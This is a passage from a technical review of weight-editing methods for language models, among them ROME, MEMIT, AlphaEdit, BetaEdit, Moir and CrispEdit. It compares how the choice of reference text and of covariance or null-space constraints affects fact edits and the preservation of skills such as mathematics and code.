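With CrispEdit, about 100 samples preserved both abilities, and larger sets brought no clear further gain. This number doesn't apply to ROME or MEMIT. A CrispEdit sample is presumably a passage with many tokens, so 100 of them supply far more than 100 keys. More importantly, CrispEdit never inverts its estimate, so a direction missing from the sample is only left unprotected, whereas in ROME and MEMIT, C^-1 steers the update towards it.

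### When the reference text lacks a skill

More text corrects sampling errors, but it can't help with a direction that really is barely used in that kind of text. Suppose we add a third direction to the earlier two-direction example, so that the covariance is diag(100, 1, 0.01) for the reference text and diag(100, 1, 50) for mathematics text. The third direction is then barely used in the reference text but heavily used in mathematics.

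The edit has key k = (1, 1, 0.1) and residual r = 1. The key's third component equals the typical size of a reference key in that direction, √0.01 = 0.1. ROME's exact update is C^-1k divided by s = k^T C^-1 k. Since C^-1k = (0.01, 1, 10) and s = 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 2.01, Δ is about (0.005, 0.498, 4.975).

Half of the edit now passes through the third direction. The key is small there, so the weight has to change by a large amount, but even a large change in this direction adds little to the disturbance computed from C. The expected disturbance is 0.50 on the reference text but about 1,238 on mathematics text, where nearly all of it comes from the term 50 × 4.975².

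| Text used for C | Δ | Disturbance on reference text | Disturbance on mathematics text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text only | (0.005, 0.498, 4.975) | 0.50 | 1,238 |
| 99.4% reference, 0.6% mathematics | (0.010, 0.959, 0.310) | 0.93 | 5.7 |
| Mathematics only | (0.010, 0.990, 0.002) | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Using the mathematics covariance cuts the disturbance on mathematics to 0.99 but doubles it on the reference text. The middle row, a mixture with only 0.6 percent mathematics, is more useful in practice. It raises the third entry of C from 0.01 to 0.31, which removes more than 99 percent of the damage. A small share of the text can therefore provide most of a skill's protection, as long as the skill uses its own directions strongly.

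Tuning λ is a poor substitute because it changes only the length of a single edit's Δ. A MEMIT update that achieved half the edit would still cause a disturbance of about 309 on mathematics text.

### Wikipedia against a model's own training text

Kwon and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model. They chose OLMo-2-7B-Instruct because its developers have published its pretraining text, a mixture called OLMo-Mix. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch and varied only the text used to estimate C. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

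| Text used for C | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia articles from the Dolma corpus | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| OLMo-Mix | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |

The GSM8K scores support the explanation. A second version of Wikipedia barely helped, while the broad mixture added 13 points over the usual baseline. That difference is too large to attribute to chance on a test with more than 1,300 questions. The amount of text can't explain it either, because Kwon and colleagues estimated the mixture's C from 100,000 tokens of each of five kinds of text, and the Wikipedia baseline's C from about 54.8 million tokens.

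The HumanEval results don't fit Kwon and colleagues' reading of the Dolma row, which they take as confirmation that the narrowness of Wikipedia causes the damage. That row has 9.2 of the 9.8 points of improvement on HumanEval, even though its reference text contains only encyclopedia articles. Perhaps the two versions of Wikipedia differ in formatting that matters for code. The improvement could also be partly noise, since 9.2 points on HumanEval is only 15 problems and the model had one attempt at each.

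OLMo-Mix is 95.4 percent web text, 2.1 percent code, 2.1 percent scientific papers, 0.6 percent mathematics and 0.1 percent Wikipedia, so the improvement on GSM8K didn't require much mathematics, although web pages contain some too. However, efficacy fell from 83 percent to 79, and generalization from 44 percent to 38. Even when C was estimated from the model's own pretraining text, the model lost more than a third of its score on GSM8K.

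### Text that the model writes itself

Few developers publish their training text. Even if published, pretraining text would omit the later stages of training, in which developers fine-tune the model on example conversations and on answers that people preferred. Kwon and colleagues' method, Moir, avoids both problems by generating the reference text with the model itself.

Moir draws one token uniformly at random from the vocabulary and lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, sampling from its full probability distribution. It repeats this 100,000 times and estimates C from the unfiltered results in the usual way. This gave 17 million tokens for OLMo-2, 24 million for Llama-3.1 and 25 million for Qwen3. Generating the text took about two hours per model, and computing C took another 15 minutes.

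The random token is meant to vary the text. When Kwon and colleagues prompted OLMo-2 with only the beginning-of-text marker, more than 52 percent of the samples opened with the chat marker for an assistant's turn. Many of these continued with a solution to an imaginary mathematics problem, a refusal of an imaginary request, or "Certainly!" After one random token, no opening token appeared in more than 0.66 percent of samples, and the output included SQL queries, C++ code, French prose and a report on a cycling race.

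One random token helps, but four did slightly worse than one. Kwon and colleagues explain that a model can recover from one odd token within a word or two, while a run of four is nearly always nonsense unlike anything in its training data. The nonsense stays in the context and makes the continuation less like ordinary text.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A combined score for six benchmarks, averaged over runs with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 edits, is 0.544 with no random token at the start, 0.607 with one, 0.578 with two, 0.575 with three and 0.565 with four. Much of the decline from one token to four comes from the runs with 5,000 edits, which left all the models badly damaged. Without those runs, one token still scores highest (0.758), but four tokens (0.748) score higher than two (0.745) or three (0.733). The results support using a random token more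 clearly than using exactly one.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that self-generated text resembles the data from the later stages of training. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to whole documents, and by this measure Wikipedia is three to four times as far from that data as Moir's text is. But the measure reduces each document to a single number, so two texts could score the same while using quite different input directions.

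### Results by subject

Moir's largest gain came on Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, an editor that changes weights only along input directions in which the reference keys have almost no component. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 edits in one batch.

| Benchmark | Unedited (%) | C from Wikipedia (%) | C from Moir (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88.2 | 10.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.0 | 53.5 | 67.7 |
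| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.5 | 35.3 | 51.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.9 | 63.6 | 70.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 67.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |

Mathematics performance fell most under the Wikipedia covariance, and code performance fell about as much. After 10,000 edits, the HumanEval score was 9.1 percent with Wikipedia and 50.0 percent with Moir. Kwon and colleagues describe encyclopedic recall as intact under Wikipedia, but the score on MMLU, which tests the kind of knowledge an encyclopedia covers, fell by almost 20 points.

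Part of Moir's gain might come from weaker edits. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3, efficacy was 62.0 percent with Wikipedia and only 47.4 percent with Moir, and a failed edit may do less harm. But weaker editing can't account for most of the difference, because GSM8K scores also differ widely between runs that stored similar numbers of facts. With Wikipedia, 5,000 edits stored roughly 4,000 facts (80.9 percent efficacy), and GSM8K fell to 12.4 percent. With Moir, 10,000 edits stored roughly 4,700 facts, and GSM8K was still 75.9 percent.

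The choice of text made little difference to the other two models under AlphaEdit. After 20,000 edits, OLMo-2 scored 74.5 percent on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 75.5 percent with Moir, while Llama-3.1 scored 71.8 percent and 71.6 percent. But AlphaEdit also made few successful edits on these models. With the Wikipedia covariance, its efficacy was 25 percent on OLMo-2 and 39 percent on Llama-3.1.

The best evidence that a better C can protect abilities without weakening the edits comes from MEMIT on Llama-3.1. After 2,000 edits in a batch, Moir raised GSM8K from 4.0 to 37.5 percent and MMLU from 31.6 to 44.9 percent, and efficacy rose slightly, from 91.6 to 93.0 percent. On OLMo-2 and Qwen3, Moir also protected GSM8K, but efficacy fell by about four to six points.

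On OLMo-2, Moir did about as well as the actual pretraining text, OLMo-Mix. The GSM8K score after 2,000 MEMIT edits was 48.3 percent with Moir and 48.5 percent with OLMo-Mix. After 3,000 edits, the scores were 21.1 and 18.5 percent. A better reference text delayed the collapse in mathematics under MEMIT but did not prevent it, and by 5,000 edits GSM8K was at 5.1 percent or lower with all three covariances.

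Whether Wikipedia is an adequate reference text also seems to depend on the editing method. CrispEdit used only Wikipedia text and kept the model's GSM8K score close to its original level through 3,000 edits. It differs from MEMIT and AlphaEdit in its constraint, its training procedure and the layers it changes, so it is hard to tell which difference made Wikipedia sufficient.

Kwon and colleagues tested two editors on instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and left larger models and base models to future work. They also warn that Moir depends on the model producing varied text. If heavy fine-tuning has made the model's output monotonous, the samples may miss rare skills, and nobody would notice from the samples alone. A strong mixture of outside text might close part of the gap with Moir.

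Beginning the text with a random token makes it more varied, but may also leave another gap by removing much of the material that would protect a model's refusal of harmful requests. None of the six benchmarks would reveal this gap. Kwon and colleagues print thirty examples begun without a random token and label five of them as refusals. They label none of the thirty examples begun with a random token as refusals. These are selected examples, so they prove little.

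### Lists of things to keep

Sampled text protects behaviour on average. An editor can also name particular things that should stay the same. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this for models that generate images from text. They edit the matrices that pass the prompt's word vectors to the image network, for instance so that an artist's name has the same effect as the word "art". Alongside the list of concepts to change, the user supplies a list P of concepts to keep. The resulting update is

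Δ = R K1^T (K_P K_P^T + K1K1^T)^-1,

where the columns of K_P are the vectors of the kept concepts. This is MEMIT's formula with the list in place of λC. Replacing the list with a multiple of the identity matrix gives an earlier method called TIME, which resists changes equally in every direction. Gandikota and colleagues point out that such a general penalty can allow an edit about doctors to alter how the model draws teachers.

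In their largest test, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and put all the others on the list. Image quality on everyday prompts was nearly unchanged after 100 erasures. FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), rose from 14.5 to 15.1. After 500 erasures it was 72.4. The cause of this larger rise is unclear, because each erased artist also came off the list, so fewer artists were protected as more were erased. The list also helped artists who were neither erased nor listed. They changed less than under other methods, presumably because their names have vectors similar to those of listed artists.

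A list of concepts to preserve gives less protection to concepts unlike its entries. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compares how well editing methods change arbitrary concepts rather than artists. Only three methods kept the model's general ability to generate images after 30 edits, and Unified Concept Editing was not one of them. A short list also leaves some directions uncovered, because a handful of concepts can't span every dimension. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method for erasing concepts, includes an extra term in its objective to guarantee an inverse.

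A list of specific keys to protect can be combined with sampled text. Adding w k′k′^T to λC for a key k′ whose output should not change shrinks a single edit's effect on that key by a factor of roughly 1 + w s′/λ, where s′ = k′^T C^-1 k′. For GPT-J, with λ = 15,000 and the average s′ of 16,384, listing a key once (w = 1) roughly halves the effect, and w = 10 reduces it to about a twelfth. Facts about one person share a key, so listing Kobe Bryant once would help protect both his birthplace and his sport. General abilities such as arithmetic use too many keys to list, so protecting them still requires sampled text.

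### How to choose

For ROME or MEMIT, ten keys per dimension is a sensible minimum, and more is better if an important skill appears in only a small part of the text. Beyond that, variety matters more than volume. Someone who knows how people use the model should sample from that use, including conversations in the model's own chat format, code, mathematics, and harmful requests with the model's refusals. If no such data exist, Moir's text is a better default than Wikipedia, ideally with some refusals added. To protect facts close to the edited ones, a list of names is more precise than either and takes little effort to put together.

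Protecting more directions leaves fewer for the edit, so the mixture should not include every kind of text. After 2,000 edits to OLMo-2, generalization was about six points lower with the broad mixture than with Wikipedia. The model still scored slightly higher on MMLU with the mixture, so even a model that mostly answers encyclopedic questions may gain from some variety in the reference text.

Keeping a separate C for each kind of text lets an editor change the mixture weights without running the model again, because the covariance of a mixture is the weighted average of the separate covariances. Kwon and colleagues built the covariance for OLMo-Mix this way. For Llama-3-8B, the matrices for five kinds of text and five layers would take about 20 GB. Separate matrices also let an editor calculate an update's expected disturbance on each kind of text before applying it. In the three-direction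 example, the expected disturbance would be 0.50 on the reference text and 1,238 on mathematics, so the editor would give mathematics more weight and compute Δ again.

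## Forbidding change in protected directions

MEMIT's penalty discourages changes in the input directions that the reference text uses heavily. A stricter rule forbids changes in every direction the text uses and leaves the rest free. AlphaEdit, which Kwon and colleagues tested alongside MEMIT, follows this rule and comes with a proof that the edited layer's output on the reference keys stays exactly the same. The proof is correct, but one of its premises normally fails for real language models.

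### Deriving the projected update

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the null space of the reference keys, which is the set of input directions at right angles to every key. An editor can find it from the matrix K0K0^T without storing the keys. For any direction u, u^T K0K0^T u is the sum of (u·k)² over all reference keys, so it is zero only if every key is at right angles to u.

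The editor computes the eigenvectors of K0K0^T, keeps those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projector

P = Û Û^T.

Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its components in the null space, so P K0 = 0. AlphaEdit then considers only updates of the form Δ = DP, where D can be any matrix of the right size. Such an update sees only the part of a key that survives the projection. Among these updates, AlphaEdit picks the one that minimises

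‖DP K1 − R‖² + ‖DP Kp‖² + α‖DP‖².

The first term makes the new edits, and the second, the history term, protects the keys Kp of past edits. The last is a ridge penalty, which charges equally for changes in all permitted directions. Fang and colleagues set α to 1 in their formula. The covariance penalty from MEMIT has gone, because an update confined to the null space would make it zero anyway. Writing A for K1K1^T + KpKp^T, the solution is

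Δ = R K1^T P (AP + αI)^-1.

This expression does not visibly end in P, but Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, show that it can be rewritten so that it does. Since P(AP + αI) = (PA + αI)P, the projector can move past the inverse, which gives Δ = R K1^T (PA + αI)^-1 P. The guarantee follows in one line:

(W + Δ)K0 = W K0 + R K1^T (PA + αI)^-1 P K0 = W K0.

If P K0 = 0 held exactly in every edited layer, the edited model would process the reference text exactly as the original did. The first edited layer would produce the same output as before, so the next edited layer would receive the same keys, and so on. The same would hold for any other text whose keys are linear combinations of reference keys.

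An exact guarantee would also block many edits. If the key k of an edited subject is a combination of reference keys, then Pk = 0 and Δk = 0, so the edit has no effect. For example, Wikipedia has an article on Michael Jordan, so an editor that kept W's output unchanged on all of Wikipedia could not change the sport the model associates with him at this layer.

### The reported gains

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with seven other editors. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, without restoring the model between batches. These are some of their CounterFact results, including RECT, an editor that keeps only the largest entries of each update:

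| Model and editor | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 526.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 |

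The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 36.7 percent from one added line of code. The abstract describes this as the gain from adding the projection to most editors of this family, while the introduction describes it as AlphaEdit's lead over the best baselines. Neither description matches the paper's more detailed averages. AlphaEdit beats the best baseline by an average of 12.54 percent in efficacy and 16.78 percent in generalization. Adding the projection to MEMIT, RECT and a third editor, PRUNE, improved their editing scores by an average of 28.24 percent and their general abilities by 42.65 percent.

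AlphaEdit's gains over MEMIT are large, particularly on Llama-3, whatever the correct average is. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code on the same three models and got nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity, but they could not reproduce the fluency scores. The code's text generator appeared to be faulty, but replacing it did not stop edited models from writing incoherent text.

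Specificity on Llama-3 fell by more than 21 points even with AlphaEdit, so the method doesn't preserve all other facts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the reference keys and their combinations. But Wikipedia mentions many of the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact, so one would expect an exact guarantee to protect them better.

### An almost empty null space

K0K0^T normally has full rank, as Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit*. Millions of reference keys in a space of 14,336 dimensions leave no direction completely unused. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, P is zero, and AlphaEdit can't make any edit.

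Fang and colleagues therefore treat small eigenvalues as zero. A footnote in the AlphaEdit paper sets the cut-off at 0.01, but Liu and colleagues use 0.02 and attribute that value to AlphaEdit. The cut-off seems to apply to the average C rather than the sum K0K0^T, since the penalty weights in *BetaEdit* are on the same scale as MEMIT's λ. With any such cut-off, P K0 is no longer zero, and the remaining change in the layer's output on reference keys is called leakage.

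A projected update has no component along any eigenvector of C whose σᵢ exceeds the cut-off τ, so its expected disturbance is at most τ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. The disturbance therefore stays small as long as the update is small, but it is the ridge penalty, not the projection, that limits the update's size.

The usual cut-off also protects very few directions. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceeded the cut-off in the projector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. P is then almost the identity matrix, and the supposed null space contains more than 99 percent of all directions. Most of these are weak individually, but together they matter. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1 percent of the singular values of K0 made up just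 over 23 percent of their total in both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. The paper's editor, GEdit, instead protects as many of the strongest directions as it takes to cover a fixed share of the keys' variance, for example 85 percent.

GEdit's derivation also makes the link between penalties and projections explicit, because its projection is the limit of a penalty that grows without bound in the protected directions. This puts MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the same footing. Both charge a price for changing W's response to each direction. MEMIT charges λσ, while AlphaEdit charges an infinite price above the cut-off and α everywhere below it. With λ = 15,000, a cut-off of 0.02 and the value α = 10 that Liu and colleagues use, the prices for three directions are:

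| Strength σ of the direction in C | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | infinite |
| 0.019 | 285 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |

AlphaEdit restricts change more than MEMIT does in the strongest directions and the very weakest ones, but much less in between. Just below the cut-off, its penalty on change is less than a twenty-eighth of MEMIT's, so an edit can change the weights in these moderately used directions with little penalty.

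### Leakage in practice, and BetaEdit's remedy

Liu and colleagues measured leakage directly by making 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on Llama-3-8B and tracking the size of the total change in the layer's output on the reference keys. Under an exact guarantee, this change would have stayed at zero, but it grew throughout the run, with and without the history term, and was often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit allows changes in directions just below the cut-off, which probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues blame the accumulated leakage for models collapsing after long runs of edits. The two do occur together, but large weight changes could cause both.

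Their editor, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's covariance penalty inside the projection:

Δ = R K1^T P (αI + (K1K1^T + λK0K0^T)P)^-1.

In the permitted directions, the penalty on a change becomes α + λσ, so it is again larger for moderately used directions than for rarely used ones. With λ = 3,000, the penalty at σ = 0.019 rises from 10 to 67, while the penalty at σ = 0.0001 hardly changes.

Liu and colleagues made 5,000 edits to Llama-3 with λ set to 0, 10, 100, 500, 3,000 and 10,000. With λ at 0 or 10, both efficacy and specificity collapsed to nearly zero. Larger values improved both, but at 10,000 the constraint had begun to prevent edits, although specificity was high. Meng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied λ in MEMIT, so the projection did not remove the need to balance editing against preservation.

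The penalty matters more for some models than others. Removing it also caused Qwen3-4B to collapse in the 5,000-edit CounterFact test, but on GPT-J efficacy fell only from 96.6 to 95.9 percent. BetaEdit also recomputes the projector periodically to cover past edits, and both measures were necessary to prevent collapse in its runs on Llama-3 and Qwen3.

Merging updates can also introduce leakage after the projection. Sugawara and Okada studied a setting in which institutions separately edit copies of the same model and merge their updates. An existing merging rule multiplies each update on the right by a matrix Mᵢ, computed from the keys of the edits, before adding the updates. Applying the merged update to a reference key k gives terms of the form DᵢPMᵢk. These can be non-zero even if Pk = 0, because Mᵢ can map a protected direction to a permitted one.

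In a test on GPT-2 XL, ten institutions made 500 edits each. Up to 14 percent of the merged update, measured by norm, lay outside the permitted directions. Efficacy was 79.7 percent and specificity was 60.2 percent, compared with 97.1 and 64.4 percent when one editor made all 5,000 edits. A plain average of the updates would have stayed within the permitted directions, since scaling an update doesn't change its direction. Setting small entries of Δ to zero after the projection, as RECT does to its own updates, would generally break the constraint too.

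### Projection against an exact fit

Even with the best cut-off, projection cannot disturb the reference text less than ROME does for the same edit. ROME's update is the least disturbing matrix with Δk = r, and any projected update that makes the edit exactly also satisfies Δk = r. The same argument applies to a single MEMIT edit, which is a scaled-down ROME update and makes only part of the change. No projected update that achieves the same share of the edit has a lower expected disturbance.

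In the two-direction example, with C = diag(100, 1), k = (1, 1) and r = 1, protecting the first direction leaves only the second for the edit. The projected update is (0, 1), and its disturbance is 1.00, compared with 0.990 for ROME. ROME's disturbance is about one percent lower because it also makes a very small change in the heavily used direction, which the projection forbids.

The comparison can change if the text that matters differs from the text used for C. In the three-direction example, C is diag(100, 1, 0.01) for the reference text and diag(100, 1, 50) for mathematics, and the key is (1, 1, 0.1). The table shows exact edits that protect different directions, as AlphaEdit would make them if α were close to zero.

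| Update | Δ | Disturbance on reference text | Disturbance on mathematics text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (0.005, 0.498, 4.975) | 0.50 | 1,238 |
| Projection, first direction protected | (0, 0.990, 0.099) | 0.98 | 1.47 |
| Projection, first two protected | (0, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 5,000 |

With only the first direction protected, AlphaEdit does twice as much damage as ROME on the reference text but almost none on mathematics. This is because its ridge penalty penalises changes in the second and third directions equally, so AlphaEdit, unlike ROME, is not pushed towards a large change in the third.

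A stricter cut-off that protects the first two directions forces the whole edit into the third and does four times as much damage to mathematics as ROME. It also makes the edit less complete. For a single edit, an AlphaEdit update achieves a fraction k^T P k/(α + k^T P k) of the intended change. At α = 1, that fraction is 50 percent with one direction protected and 1 percent with two.

AlphaEdit may therefore protect skills missing from the reference text better than ROME or MEMIT. With a Wikipedia covariance, however, it did not prevent the collapse in mathematics that Kwon and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B.

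### What else could explain AlphaEdit's gains

AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in having a projector, a ridge penalty and a history term. Meng and colleagues derived MEMIT without a history term. Fang and colleagues print a version of its formula with one, but they say they used the original code for the baselines, so MEMIT may have run without it. A fair test of the projection would give both editors the same history term.

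Liu and colleagues did this when comparing BetaEdit with other methods. After 300 single edits to Llama-3, MEMIT scored 99.3 percent on efficacy, 61.0 percent on generalization and 21.5 percent on specificity, while AlphaEdit scored 97.3, 71.5 and 19.4 percent. Specificity was only 22.3 percent before any edits because they counted only the model's top answer. AlphaEdit generalized better to paraphrases but damaged neighbouring facts slightly more. After 5,000 edits, its efficacy was zero, while MEMIT's was still 87.1 percent. The history term could therefore account for much of AlphaEdit's original lead.

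Yang and colleagues tested the projector and the ridge penalty, α, separately, using about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. Switching off the projector made little difference to efficacy, generalization or specificity over most of the range of α. Lowering α to 0.00001, by contrast, made the updates grow by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. From 0.001 upwards, the updates stayed bounded, and the average of the three scores varied by only 0.8 points between 0.001 and 1.

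Lowering the cut-off made the projector stricter, which improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. This would be expected if the protected directions also carry much of the information that identifies the edited subject.

These experiments support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that AlphaEdit's stability comes mainly from the ridge penalty. Their claim that the projector contributes little is less secure, because two of their own results count against it. With α = 0.001, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 74.95 percent, while a variant with the same uniform penalty but no projector, which they ran as a control for their own method, had 72.22 percent. The gap of 2.7 points is well above the 0.3-point standard deviation between repeated AlphaEdit runs. The variant also used no reference text, so information about ordinary text seems to have added less than three points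 of specificity in this setting.

Fang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they estimated P from less text. With a tenth of the usual amount, specificity on Llama-3 fell from 67.9 to 56.1 percent, while efficacy and generalization dropped by about four points each. It is hard to see why a poorer projector should lower specificity over four times as much as having no projector. Fang and colleagues made twice as many edits, which may explain some of the difference. Oddly, their CounterFact specificity for both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL is identical to two decimal places whether they used a tenth or a fifth of the text.

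The comparisons with and without the projector also don't measure general abilities. P protects the few dozen directions that ordinary text uses most, so changing them might affect grammar or reasoning more than facts about a neighbouring athlete. It would be worth testing these abilities before dropping the projector. Keeping it adds little time during editing, since AlphaEdit and MEMIT took about the same time per batch in tests by Fang and colleagues, though the editor still has to compute C and its eigenvectors beforehand.

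### Failures on Gemma and Phi

Suresh and Hariharan also applied AlphaEdit to five newer models, making 2,000 CounterFact edits to each. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8 percent and a drop in specificity from 84.0 to only 80.0 percent. On Llama-3.2-3B, the results resembled those for the original Llama-3, and on Llama-3.2-1B they were somewhat worse. AlphaEdit failed on the other two models:

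| Model | Efficacy before → after (%) | Generalization before → after (%) | Specificity before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 16.6 → 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 |

Editing badly damaged the Gemma model. Its efficacy on ZsRE, the share of edited questions it answered correctly, fell from 10.9 percent before editing to 0.4 percent afterwards.

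Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits fail because Gemma2 has a normalization layer that it applies to the output of the feed-forward block before adding it to the hidden state. They did not test this by changing the layer or correcting for it, but it is plausible. The editor calculates how far the hidden state should move and changes W to add that amount, but the normalization then rescales W's output, so the hidden state moves by a different amount. If W's output on a reference key is unchanged, the normalized output is unchanged too, so the layer does not invalidate the mathematics of the projection, as Suresh and Hariharan suggest it does.

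Suresh and Hariharan's explanation for Phi3 is weaker. They say that Phi3 stores several matrices in fused form, which may cause the editor to read the subject's key from the wrong place. But the fused matrices they name belong to the attention module and the first half of the feed-forward block, not to W. Fused matrices also can't explain why the unedited model scored close to 50 percent on all three measures, when the other unedited models gave the true answer the higher probability on at least 78 percent of neighbouring prompts. Suresh and Hariharan say that their evaluation of Phi3 works correctly, but these scores suggest a fault in how they loaded or tested the model. They had already found one such fault with Gemma2, whose tokenizer added an extra token at the start of each answer and shifted the measured probabilities.

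Neither failure is evidence about the projection specifically, since Suresh and Hariharan ran no other editor on these models. They describe ROME and MEMIT as having no term to protect other knowledge, although both use C for that purpose. MEMIT finds keys and values the same way AlphaEdit does, so it would probably have the same problems. Results from Fang and colleagues on earlier models in these families fit this guess. On phi-1.5, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of only 70.8 percent and RECT only 58.2 percent.

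## Limiting changes by their effect on the model's loss

MEMIT and AlphaEdit both limit changes to the output of the edited layer, even when those changes don't affect the model's answers. If the later layers don't use one direction of that output, an edit could shift the output along it for every subject without changing any answer. MEMIT would still penalise this shift like any other, and AlphaEdit would prevent it for the input directions it protects. Covariance constraints may therefore rule out harmless updates that would have achieved the intended edit.

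The alternative is to measure damage at the network's output, using the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token in the text. A curvature constraint limits updates in the weight directions that most affect this loss on reference text.

### Two methods from continual learning

Training a network on a second task often ruins its performance on the first, and continual learning is the field that tries to prevent this. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Once the network has learned task A, EWC keeps a copy θ_A of the weights and an importance score F_i for each one. During training on task B, it minimises

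L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to task A. F_i is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to weight i. Near a minimum of the loss, F_i approximates the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from that minimum.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the networks forgot earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting while still letting the networks learn new tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the result and found that EWC made learning new tasks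 slightly less efficient.

In another experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights with low F_i hurt the score less than uniform noise, so F_i does identify important weights. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-F_i weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. Methods that rely on null spaces may have the same problem.

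EWC also scores each weight separately. If two entries of the key are always equal, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, but EWC penalises both changes. A covariance matrix records that the two entries vary together.

Adam-NSCL, introduced by Wang, Li and colleagues in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (2021), constrains updates using the feature covariance, not the loss. It applies much the same projection as AlphaEdit, but to every step of ordinary training. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) describes the projector as keeping only directions with eigenvalue zero. *LibContinual* (2025) reports that in practice Adam-NSCL keeps every direction whose singular value is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one, so its null space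 is approximate too.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reprints scores for Adam-NSCL and EWC from the paper by Wang and colleagues. On three sequences of image-recognition tasks, Adam-NSCL's final accuracy was 75.0, 75.6 and 59.1 percent, compared with 70.8, 71.7 and 52.3 percent for EWC, and forgetting was almost equal. Adam-NSCL did better even though its constraint, unlike EWC's, ignores the loss, perhaps because EWC scores each weight separately and so approximates the loss's curvature only crudely.

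### CrispEdit's constraint

CrispEdit combines the two ideas, taking the loss from EWC and the projection from Adam-NSCL. Ikram and colleagues start from a constrained problem: choose weights θ that minimise the loss on the edits, subject to

d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε,

where L_cap is the average loss on reference text, θ₀ the original weights, d a measure of distance and ε a small tolerance. Checking this directly would mean running the reference text through the model again and again during editing, so they use a quadratic approximation. With δ = θ − θ₀, a Taylor expansion gives

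L_cap(θ) − L_cap(θ₀) ≈ ∇L_cap·δ + ½ δ^T H δ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. If θ₀ is a minimum of L_cap, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. But developers normally stop training a language model before it converges, and the reference text is only a stand-in for the training data, so the gradient is unlikely to be zero.

Ikram and colleagues remove the gradient term by choosing a different distance. If z is the model's output before the edit, z′ its output afterwards and ℓ the loss, the Bregman divergence is

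ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z)·(z′ − z).

The divergence is the change in loss minus its linear approximation around the outputs z. Its value and gradient are both zero at θ₀, even if training has not converged, so the leading term of its expansion in δ is ½ δ^T G δ. Here G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, E[J^T H_z J], where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs.

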